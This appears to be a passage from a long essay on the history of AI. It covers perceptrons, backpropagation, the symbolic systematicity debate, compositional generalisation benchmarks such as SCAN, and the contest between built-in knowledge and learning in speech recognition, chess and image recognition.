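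People commonly explain such modest results after so much work by saying either that the approach was wrong or that nobody had the money or computers to test it properly. Voss and Jovanović combine these explanations in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). They suspect that no project has yet had both the right theory and adequate funding, and they criticise existing cognitive architectures as inefficient, too modular and lacking a deep theory of learning. They doubt that hardware is the main obstacle, given what ChatGPT can do on existing machines. Voss runs a company that develops such an architecture, so he has an interest in concluding that a better-funded one would succeed.

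Loss of funding stopped some projects early, most obviously BICA. But Cyc had decades of work and a large budget, and still depended on people to write its knowledge. Soar has run on computers thousands of times faster than those of 1987, and its agents still usually begin with hand-written rules. Chunking mainly stores conclusions that Soar's own reasoning has already reached, so greater speed would not have changed what it does, and large amounts of text would have been of little use to it.

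The fault therefore more likely lies in how these systems learned. None of them had a mechanism that could absorb large amounts of raw experience and form its own terms for describing it. Their record is much weaker evidence about how they arranged memory and control, because no one before 2017 had combined that arrangement with a learner powerful enough to supply the knowledge it needed. Developers have since begun to try this with language agents modelled on cognitive architectures.

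## Networks that learn and the objection that they lack symbols, 1958 to 2023

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, described the *perceptron*, a simple neural network that learned to classify patterns from labelled examples. Newell and Simon were then writing down how people solve problems, while Rosenblatt was trying to build a machine that needed no such description. His hardware version of the perceptron had 400 light sensors wired, mostly at random, to a layer of "association units". Training changed only the weights between those units and the outputs.

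An output unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant called the bias. It outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If the output should have been 1, the rule adds the inputs to the weights and 1 to the bias. If it should have been 0, the rule subtracts them. Suppose the unit has to learn "or", which is 1 when at least one of two inputs is 1. It starts with zeros everywhere and goes repeatedly through the cases (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). It makes four mistakes:

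| Input | Total | Output | Correct output | New weights | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The total is now simply the sum of the two inputs, which gives the right answer in all four cases.

The *perceptron convergence theorem* guarantees that if any setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, the rule will find such a setting after a finite number of mistakes. Few learning algorithms have such a strong guarantee. The number of mistakes is at most $(R/\gamma)^2$, where $R$ is the length of the longest input, counting the bias as an extra input that is always 1, and $\gamma$ is the distance from the best possible dividing plane to the nearest example. For "or", the limit is 27 mistakes.

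### What a single layer cannot represent

For "exclusive-or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, no suitable weights exist. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $b$, the unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

$$b \le 0,\qquad w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b\le 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$. Because $b$ is zero or negative, $w_1+w_2+b$ is at least as large, so it is also positive, which contradicts the last condition. Rosenblatt's rule will therefore keep changing the weights forever.

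Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert examined such limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Rosenblatt's association units could in principle have supplied whatever extra features a task needed, so Minsky and Papert asked how much of the image each unit would need as input. They showed that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points in an image is odd, which is exclusive-or on a larger scale, only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. No amount of training lets a perceptron do this if each unit is connected to only a small patch. They also suspected, without proof, that adding trainable layers would not help much.

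The first of these results still supports the architecture side, since no learning rule can find what the network has no way to represent. But the remedy was simple. A network can compute exclusive-or if it has two "hidden" units between the inputs and the output, where one computes "or", the other computes "and", and the output subtracts the second from the first. People knew this in 1969, but they had no good rule for training the hidden units, because the examples include only the correct output and not what each hidden unit should compute.

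### Backpropagation

*Backpropagation* solves that problem by calculating how much each weight in the network contributed to the error. Several researchers had found versions of it before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. The method requires units whose output changes smoothly, instead of switching abruptly at a threshold as Rosenblatt's did.

Suppose a network has one input $x$, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes $h_i = 1/(1+e^{-w_i x})$, and the output is $y=v_1h_1+v_2h_2$. The input is 1, the correct output $t$ is 1, and the weights start at $w_1=w_2=0$, $v_1=1$ and $v_2=-1$.

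1. Run the network forwards. Both hidden units output 0.5, so $y$ is 0. The error, $E=\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, is 0.5.
2. Find how the error responds to the output. A small increase in $y$ changes $E$ by $y-t=-1$ times that increase, so $y$ ought to rise.
3. Find how the error responds to the output weights. Multiply the −1 by the activity of each hidden unit, which gives −0.5 for both $v_1$ and $v_2$.
4. Send the −1 back through the output weights. It becomes −1 for the first hidden unit and +1 for the second, because the second one pushes the output down. Multiply by the slope of each hidden unit's curve, $h(1-h)=0.25$, and by the input. The results are −0.25 for $w_1$ and +0.25 for $w_2$.
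5. Move each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of one half, $v_1$ becomes 1.25, $v_2$ becomes −0.75, $w_1$ becomes 0.125 and $w_2$ becomes −0.125.

On the next run the output is about 0.31, and the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.24. In a deeper network, step 4 repeats for every layer. A single backward pass calculates how each weight affects the error, and it takes only a few times as much computation as running the network forwards. This is why the method still works with billions of weights.

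Backpropagation has no general guarantee like Rosenblatt's and can settle on a poor solution, but in practice it usually learned exclusive-or and much else. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a network with one large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of a fixed number of bounded inputs. The structure that removed Minsky and Papert's limit was therefore generic and did not have to be designed for exclusive-or. After that, critics had more success questioning what networks would learn from a limited set of examples than what they could represent.

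### The past tense of English verbs

In 1986, Rumelhart and James McClelland offered a test case, a network that produced the past tense of English verbs without a stored rule or a list of exceptions. Linguists had assumed that English speakers know both the rule "add *-ed*" and a list of exceptions. The network had 460 input units, which described the sounds of a verb in overlapping groups of three, and 460 output units, which described the sounds of its past tense. It had no hidden layer, and Rumelhart and McClelland trained its weights with a version of Rosenblatt's learning rule.

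Rumelhart and McClelland trained their network to form the past tense, first on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then on 410 more, most of them regular. The network got the first ten right. After the others were added, it began adding *-ed* to irregular verbs it had previously got right, but it later recovered. Children go through a similar sequence, saying "went", then "goed", then "went" again. On 86 verbs it had not been trained on, the network got about nine in ten of the sound features right. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a system can behave as if it follows a rule without containing one.

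Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a detailed critique. Although the network got nine in ten features right, it failed on about a third of the new regular verbs, producing "membled" as the past tense of "mail", for example. Because it received only sounds, it could not learn that "ring" becomes "rang" while "wring" becomes "wrung". Its childlike dip came largely from the sudden addition of hundreds of regular verbs to its training, and children's vocabularies show no such jump. They also pointed out that the network could learn to reverse the sounds of a word as easily as to leave them unchanged, although no human language forms its past tense by reversing sounds.

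Much of this criticism applied only to one network, which had a crude code for sounds and no hidden layer. Later networks fixed some of the faults. The point about reversal was more serious because it concerned inductive bias. A learner that picks up absurd patterns as easily as sensible ones needs a great deal of data to tell them apart.

### The argument from systematicity

In the same year, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised an objection meant to apply to every network. Their argument was roughly as follows.

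1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Nobody has a mind with a gap where one of these thoughts should be. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property *systematicity*.
2. It is true of human minds in general, so a theory of the mind has to explain it, and merely allowing for it is not enough.
3. A "classical" architecture explains it. There the thought is a structure made of separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, each in a definite position. A mind that can build one of the two structures already has all the parts, and the rule of combination, that it needs for the other.
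4. A network as such does not explain it. Its units only excite or inhibit one another. An engineer can wire up a network that represents both thoughts, or one that represents only the first, and nothing in the theory favours either.
5. So the mind has a classical architecture, and networks are at best an account of how the brain implements it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn never claimed that networks cannot behave systematically, though people often read their argument that way. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, quote them as accepting that a network could "perfectly well implement a Classical architecture". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference between allowing systematic behaviour and explaining it. They use a language of four sentences, in which *a* or *b* stands in some relation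 to *a* or *b*. A list of the four would let a speaker use all of them, but it wouldn't explain why every speaker has exactly these four and never just three. Analysing the sentences into two terms and a relation does explain this.

This distinction matters less to someone building a machine than to a psychologist. A machine that happens to be systematic is as useful as one that has to be, as long as it stays systematic on inputs nobody has tested. The argument matters in practice because a machine that only happens to be systematic might not stay so on those inputs.

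Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist on the networks' side, agreed that systematicity needed explaining and proposed a way for networks to do it. Simply adding a vector (a list of numbers) for "John" to one for "Mary" loses the order, since the sum is the same whoever loves whom. Smolensky therefore gave the positions vectors as well, and combined each word with its position by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. Let John be (1, 2), Mary be (3, 1), the position of lover be (1, 0) and the position of beloved be (0, 1). Then "John loves Mary" is

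$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the names gives a different matrix, with the same two columns in the opposite order. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for "lover" returns the vector for the person who loves. This *tensor product representation* works with long vectors and many positions, and a network can carry out all the steps. Fodor and his colleague Brian McLaughlin answered that Smolensky had shown how to build a systematic network, which nobody doubted was possible, but that networks in general remained "absolutely indifferent" to whether they were systematic.

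The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa then made the same complaint about classical architectures. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his example of a symbol-processing computer that has words for John, Mary, Jane and loving, but whose program lets it write "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". The computer is fully classical, because its sentences have parts that determine the meaning of the whole, but it is not systematic. A classical theorist has to add that the program contains no such restriction, just as Smolensky had to add that the network uses tensor products.

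Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that symbol systems are systematic *by default*. Blocking "Mary loves John" takes an extra clause in the grammar, so only such a gap needs a special explanation. This is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the architecture guarantees systematicity. The remaining claim is again about inductive bias, or which solutions come easily to which kind of system. Experimenters can test it by training networks and seeing how they handle combinations that were not in the training data.

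### SCAN

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known test of this kind in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), which they published at a conference in 2018. The test uses SCAN, a miniature language of 13 words for giving orders to an imaginary agent. "Jump" means JUMP, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. The grammar yields 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of the *recurrent* network, which reads a command one word at a time and was then the standard choice for machine translation.

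When the training commands were chosen at random, the networks did very well. After training on four-fifths of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. Another got about 93 per cent right after training on only 4 per cent. Performance fell sharply when the training and test commands differed systematically. When trained only on commands that take up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8 per cent of those requiring more actions right. In the test nearest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, the networks saw "jump" only by itself but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, and then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2 per cent right.

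Lake and Baroni examined a network's internal vectors to find out why it had failed. The vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but the nearest vector to "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had learned "jump" in isolation, so nothing in its training led it to treat the word as another verb. After training on eight commands that combined "jump" with other words, it scored 38 per cent on the rest, and after 32 it scored 88 per cent. The network could therefore learn to use "jump" in combinations, but it improved gradually and needed many examples where a person would probably need one.

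Other researchers tested how far the failure depended on the choice of network and commands. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that some simple, carefully tuned networks generalised to a new verb reasonably well. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which process a command in overlapping windows, also did better than recurrent ones, though their remaining errors followed no clear pattern. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested networks on new arrangements of only familiar words, such as "jump around right", and again found that they failed when they had to extract a rule. The choice of architecture affected the size of the problem but did not remove it.

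### Training on a stream of changing tasks

Five years later, Lake and Baroni removed most of the failure by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they first measured what people do. They gave 25 volunteers 14 examples in an invented language whose words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. "Dax" might mean a red circle, and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous circle three times". The volunteers then worked out ten new instructions, some longer than any of the examples, and got 80.7 per cent exactly right. Many of their mistakes had a pattern, such as treating every word as the name of one colour.

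The network was a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no added mechanism for symbols. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes. Each episode had its own randomly generated grammar, so a word that meant "red" in one might mean "repeat twice" in the next. Because memorised meanings didn't carry over, the network could succeed only by using the examples supplied in each episode and combining what they showed. Training a network to learn new tasks quickly is called *meta-learning*. Lake and Baroni also mixed humanlike mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people had made them.

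The researchers froze the network's weights and tested it on a grammar held back from training. When they sampled its responses, it answered correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, close to the human figure. The best of ten trained networks made no mistakes when they took its most probable response each time. They then applied the idea to SCAN by shuffling the meanings of words during training. A transformer trained in the ordinary way got 99.3 per cent of the "jump" commands wrong, compared with 0.2 per cent for one trained with the shuffling.

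This comparison is unusually clean, because the two transformers share an architecture and differ in how they learned. It refutes the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to pass this kind of test. However, Lake and Baroni chose the shuffling because they already knew which kind of generalisation they wanted, so they put into the training data a bias that a classical designer would have written into the program. The volunteers had no such practice in the laboratory, though they had used language all their lives. The method also failed completely on SCAN commands longer than those in training. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that a network trained this way does not automatically handle episodes unlike those in its training.

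Critics have since found errors well within the range the network was trained on. Goodale and Mascarenhas took the version that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic, kept the original examples and generated 100 new instructions. The network was always right on 51 of them, whichever words and colours were used, and always wrong on 25. On one instruction that closely resembled an original test item, it gave the intended answer 46 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent if a second interpretation is also accepted. Its accuracy on that instruction ranged from 16 per cent when yellow was the new colour to 62 per cent when green was. The training grammars had included words for repeating something two to eight times, but the network could not learn a word that meant nine times, or once. They also trained a new network without any "four times" words, and it could not reliably learn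 one.

Woydt and colleagues found that, ignoring the particular words and colours, 179 of the 200 grammars used for validation had a set of operations that also occurred in training. High scores on those grammars could partly reflect memory.

These are good reasons to doubt that the network had learned a general ability to combine things. They are less decisive about how it compares with people, because nobody has yet given the new instructions to human volunteers. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would do much better, and they are probably right about the missing "four times". Their more fundamental objection is that even perfect scores would not explain why minds *must* be systematic, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know. That is true, but if Aizawa is right, classical architectures can't explain it either.

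### New combinations in current models

Large language models get something like this training by accident, because the text they learn from contains an enormous variety of tasks, many with examples. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that this has largely closed the gap. Language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training data, as in a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. Even with GPT-2, from 2019, about 67 per cent of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training text. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues concede that a misspelling or a change of capitals can still alter a model's behaviour in ways that seem unsystematic. GPT-4 scored only 58 per cent on the invented-language task of 2023, a figure that Goodale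 and Mascarenhas take from Lake and Baroni's supplementary material.

Variety in the training data, rather than quantity, seems to help networks handle new combinations of properties. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that the accuracy of image-recognition networks fell by between 27 and 95 per cent on combinations missing from their training. Training on a wider variety of combinations fixed this, but adding more images of the same combinations did not. Variety may not always be enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) summarises one line of work in which larger models and more data, with good coverage of the possibilities, produced generalisation to unseen combinations, and another in which good coverage was not enough.

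Writing out intermediate steps greatly helps language models solve unfamiliar problems. A model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German in two familiar steps, even if it has never seen an English-German pair. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove that the expected error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the separate steps, and that the constant does not grow with the number of steps. The sum generally does grow, so long chains need very reliable steps. In their experiments, models trained on written-out steps solved longer and unfamiliar chains, while models trained only on questions and answers did not.

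The learning algorithm matters too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that models trained to imitate correct outputs fitted the most common combinations too closely, and that rewarding correct final answers worked better on several benchmarks. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest this is because imitation supplies worked solutions, which reinforcement learning then breaks into reusable pieces and tries in new arrangements. They also found that practice on whole solutions generalised better than practice on isolated pieces.

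Some researchers prefer to combine solutions to familiar problems outside the network. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, judge that language models are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They trained a model inside a harness that keeps a long document out of the model's input and lets the model write a program that sends small pieces to fresh copies of itself. Each copy gets only a short, familiar kind of problem. After training on short tasks, the system maintained its performance on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. The model without the harness often scored higher on the short tasks but did worse on the long ones. Designed structure clearly helped here, although the model still had to learn by reinforcement how to divide up the work.

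In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks develop Smolensky's tensor products without anyone building them in. They fitted an explicit tensor-product formula to a network's internal vectors, replaced the vectors with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still behaved the same way. It largely did, in small networks of three kinds and in seven large language models. When they edited the internal vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, the model continued as if the text had described a clever lawyer. The formula also worked for combinations of word and position it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence.

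The erratic failures suggest that the networks do not use such structure everywhere, even though they closely approximate it on chosen tasks. Some of the structure may also come from the data, since the text they learned from was written by people who use grammar, logic and programming languages. Even so, training appears to have given networks with no built-in symbols a form of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind must have from the start.

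## Built-in knowledge against search and learning in speech, vision and games, 1971 to 2023

Invented languages such as SCAN let experimenters control exactly what a network has seen. Speech, chess, photographs and Go offer less control, but people had wanted machines to handle them for decades. In each, programs built around human knowledge competed with programs that relied more on search or learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) uses all four as evidence for general methods that exploit computation. But the winning programs also contained a good deal of built-in structure, and in Go the designers measured how much some of it contributed.

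### Hearsay-II and Harpy

In 1971 a study group that included Newell recommended a five-year programme on machines that understand connected speech, and DARPA, then called ARPA, paid for it. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that almost nobody had experience with such systems. The group still set precise targets for 1976. A system should accept sentences spoken by many people and drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, though the subject could be narrow and the grammar artificial. It should misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of the sentences and use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

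Speech is ambiguous at every level. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues give the example of a listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", and must consider four phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". Their system, built mainly at Carnegie Mellon, divided the work among specialist programs called *knowledge sources*, which communicated through a shared data structure called a *blackboard*. Some turned the sound into segments, syllables and candidate words, while others dealt with grammar and meaning. Each had a condition and an action, like a production in Soar, but either could be a program of any size. A phonetician could therefore write a knowledge source without knowing how the grammar worked. The global workspace theory behind IDA and LIDA drew partly on this design.

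In one test, a speaker asked about a collection of research papers, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Knowledge sources first proposed words from the sound alone. Such guesses included only about 75 per cent of the words spoken, and a correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth among some 20 rivals. Another knowledge source therefore looked for short sequences of words that could go together, and others extended the best sequences by predicting a neighbouring word and checking it against the sound. Near the end, the blackboard still held rivals such as "are Reddy or". A scheduler chose which knowledge source to run next, favouring those likely to make the most progress.

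When the researchers ran every applicable knowledge source without the scheduler's ranking, the error rate rose from 29 to 48 per cent and processing took more than twice as long. But letting the scheduler choose the order did harm at the lowest levels, where the ratings were too unreliable to guide a search, so the designers used a fixed sequence of steps there.

Harpy, by Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy at the same university, used the same vocabulary and grammar but arranged its knowledge very differently. Before anyone spoke, a program combined the grammar, the possible pronunciations of each word and the rules for how sounds change where words meet. The result was a single network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours to compile. Every path through it spelled out a permitted sentence, sound by sound. To recognise speech, Harpy searched for the path that best matched the recording:

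1. Take the next segment of sound and compare it with every node that could continue a path still under consideration.
2. Add the score for the match to the path's total. If several paths reach the same node, keep the best.
3. Drop every path whose total is more than a fixed amount behind the leader.

*Beam search* keeps many paths when their scores are close and few when one path stands out, and it never goes back to a path it has dropped. It typically compared only about 3 per cent of the nodes with the sound.

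| At the end of the programme in 1976 | Hearsay-II | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,011 words | 1,011 words |
| Test | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 184 sentences, 5 speakers |
| Sentences with the wrong meaning | 9% | 5% |
| Millions of instructions per second of speech | 85 | 28 |

Harpy was the only system in the programme that clearly met the targets. The accuracy figures provide limited evidence, because the 9 per cent error rate represents only two mistakes in 22 sentences. A system with a true error rate of 5 per cent would make at least two mistakes on a test of that size about three times in ten. Reddy also reports that Hearsay-II got 16 per cent wrong on a test of about 100 sentences, even though they came from its training data, so Harpy's lead was probably real. Systems from two other organisations got 56 and 76 per cent of sentences wrong, but their languages were harder,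 with an average of 196 and 105 possible next words at each point, compared with about 33 in Harpy's.

Erman and colleagues suggest three reasons for Harpy's higher accuracy. First, its compiled network was so quick to search that Harpy could keep doubtful paths for longer, so it rarely discarded the right one. Second, it had better rules for the sounds between words, which they regard as an accident of how the two projects developed. Third, its builders had tuned it far more, because tests took little computing and its structure settled earlier.

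People had written nearly all the linguistic knowledge in both systems, so the contest provides little evidence about whether machines should learn such knowledge. It is evidence against using an elaborate control architecture when a simple, thorough search can cover the task. Hearsay-II's designers expected their system to compare better once tasks required kinds of knowledge that would not fit into one network. They were right that Harpy's network would become unwieldy for larger languages, but the next advance came from learning the numbers in such a network.

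### Hidden Markov models

Harpy built on Dragon, which James Baker had demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. Dragon also put all its knowledge into one network, but it attached probabilities to the links and searched every path. Over a range of tasks it got 51 per cent of sentences wrong, compared with 69 per cent for Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, but Dragon ran five to ten times slower. Harpy kept the single network, dropped the probabilities and used beam search to recover the speed.

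Dragon's network was a *hidden Markov model*. Such a model treats speech as a sequence of states that the listener cannot observe, such as the beginning, middle and end of a vowel. Each state has a probability of leading to each possible next state, and a probability of producing each kind of sound. At IBM, a group under Frederick Jelinek combined models of this type with statistics about word order. Given a recording $A$, their system looked for the words $W$ that maximise

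$$P(W)\,P(A\mid W)$$

The hidden Markov model supplies $P(A\mid W)$, the probability of the sounds if the speaker said those words. $P(W)$ comes from counts of word sequences in a large body of text. Suppose the sounds are twice as probable for "till Bob" as for "tell Bob", but "tell Bob" appears ten times as often in the text. The product $P(A\mid W)P(W)$ is then five times as large for "tell Bob".

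Training starts with rough values for the probabilities. The algorithm calculates how likely each hidden state was at each moment of the recordings, re-estimates the probabilities from those results, and repeats. Each round leaves the recordings at least as probable under the model as they were before. With enough recordings, engineers no longer had to write down every way a sound can vary. Robert Mercer of IBM said "There is no data like more data" at a meeting in 1985, according to KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program*.

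Kai-Fu Lee developed Sphinx, a system of this kind, at Carnegie Mellon. By 1990, it recognised about 96 per cent of words from new speakers, with a vocabulary of 997 words. Harpy had recognised 97 per cent with a vocabulary of similar size, but only after adjusting to each speaker with about 20 sentences. Sphinx's accuracy fell to 71 per cent without information about which words tend to follow which.

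The hidden Markov model was itself built-in structure, and one of its assumptions, that the next sound depends only on the present state, is false of speech. Engineers also wrote the pronouncing dictionaries. Neural networks took over more and more of the job from about 2010. Whisper, a transformer that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of recordings and released in 2022, has no pronouncing dictionary and no separate states for parts of a vowel. Its input is still a chart of sound energy on a frequency scale that people designed to resemble human hearing.

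### Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The machine had large amounts of both calculating power and chess knowledge, although accounts of the match often present it as a victory of brute calculation over knowledge.

A chess program looks ahead by trying each legal move, each reply, and so on to a certain depth. It scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six single moves ahead produces about 1.8 billion positions. But once the program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. This technique, *alpha-beta pruning*, cuts the number to about 86,000 if the program always looks at the best moves first.

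In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson measured how much deeper search improved play by making versions of his chess machine Belle play each other. Each extra move of depth added roughly 200 Elo points, somewhat more at shallow depths and less at greater ones. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75 per cent. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine of Belle's class ran a thousand times faster. The 1997 version of Deep Blue used 480 chess chips of his design and examined about 100 to 200 million positions a second.

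Each chip also contained an *evaluation function*, which scored a position by checking for about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file or pawns sheltering a king. Very little of the machine's chess knowledge came from learning. The team set most of the features' weights by hand, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Grandmasters prepared a book of openings, and the machine could look up perfect play in endings with only a few pieces.

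Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Before the rematch, the team roughly doubled the search speed and added to the approximately 6,400 features used to evaluate positions, so it is unclear from the improved result which change mattered more. The chips could use so much knowledge only because Hsu built it into circuits, where checking thousands of features hardly slowed the search. As with Harpy, the knowledge that helped was in a form a fast search could use. Twenty years later, self-taught programs showed that a machine could also succeed without human knowledge of how to evaluate positions.

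### From hand-made features to AlexNet

Before 2012, most systems for recognising objects in photographs learned only at the last step. Engineers first designed a way to describe the image. SIFT, a popular method, finds distinctive points and summarises the area around each with 128 numbers, which record how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each of 16 small squares. A learning algorithm then sorted the descriptions into categories. It could not improve the descriptions or use any information they left out.

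The ImageNet competition gave entrants about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test image and was marked wrong if none was correct. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best entry using hand-designed features. AlexNet learned all its features from pixels by backpropagation, which took five or six days on two graphics processors.

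AlexNet had substantial built-in knowledge of images, because its first five layers were *convolutional*. A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. This builds in the assumptions that useful patterns are local and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. AlexNet's first layer had 96 such grids, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. The layer would have needed about 44 billion if every connection between the image and its output had a separate weight. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the error on the first guess by about 2 percentage points, though each held only about 1 per cent of the network's weights.

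Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old when AlexNet appeared, and Yann LeCun had trained them to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet added better units and a way to reduce overfitting, but the largest changes were in the number of labelled images and the speed of the hardware. Both sides can fairly claim this result, because the designed structure made learning feasible at that scale but needed more data and compute to get there.

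Network architecture soon mattered again. When Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft extended a plain convolutional network from 18 layers to 34 in 2015, its error on the first guess rose from 27.9 to 28.5 per cent. The deeper network did worse even on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause. They then added shortcut connections that add the input of each pair of layers to that pair's output. With these, the error was 27.9 per cent at 18 layers and 25.0 per cent at 34. This *residual network* could represent little that a plain one could not, but backpropagation could train it at much greater depth.

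### Transformers against convolutional networks

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) tested whether convolution was necessary. They cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed the squares to a transformer as if they were words in a sentence. Each layer of this *Vision Transformer* can combine information from any two squares, however far apart. The design does not specify which squares are neighbours, so the network has to learn where each position in the sequence lies in the image.

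The result depended on the amount of data. When the researchers trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, their transformers did worse than residual networks of similar size. The two performed roughly equally when trained on 14 million images, and the transformers did better when trained on a private Google collection of 300 million. For a closer comparison, the researchers trained a transformer and a residual network of similar speed on the same random samples of that collection. The transformer was much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. Their largest model reached 88.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.5 per cent for the best comparable convolutional network, and used about a quarter of the compute.

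This resembles the polynomial example, where the learner with less built in needed more data to catch up. The transformer also learned part of the missing structure during training. Its vectors for neighbouring positions became similar, with clear rows and columns, and some units in the early layers attended mostly to nearby squares, much as a convolution does.

Later work showed that the 2020 comparison had mixed the effects of architecture and training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' mid-sized transformer had reached about 78 per cent accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone. A group at Facebook then trained a transformer of the same design on the same images, with better settings and heavier use of distorted copies. *CoAtNet* (2021) lists its accuracy as 83.1 per cent. A network half the size reached 85.1 per cent with about half the calculation per image. It combined convolution with attention,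 the transformer's way of exchanging information between positions. Some built-in structure therefore still helped when data were limited, though by much less than the original results suggested.

The same confusion had made convolutional networks look worse than they were. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised an ordinary residual network one step at a time. Training it with the recipe then used for transformers raised its accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent before any change to the design. Design changes, many copied from transformers, then raised it to about 82 per cent, slightly above the 81.3 per cent of a transformer that needed a similar amount of computation. That transformer was itself something of a hybrid, since it restricted attention to small windows of the image, and by then the two families had similar inductive biases.

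In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested the remaining claim, that convolution becomes a handicap on huge datasets. They trained convolutional networks of increasing size on about 4 billion labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. Error fell with compute along a scaling law, and after further training on ImageNet the networks matched the published accuracy of Vision Transformers with comparable compute budgets. The best reached 90.4 per cent accuracy. Among the hybrids, one *CoAtNet* model matched the leading Vision Transformer's 90.45 per cent with two-thirds of the compute, and a larger one reached 90.9 per cent.

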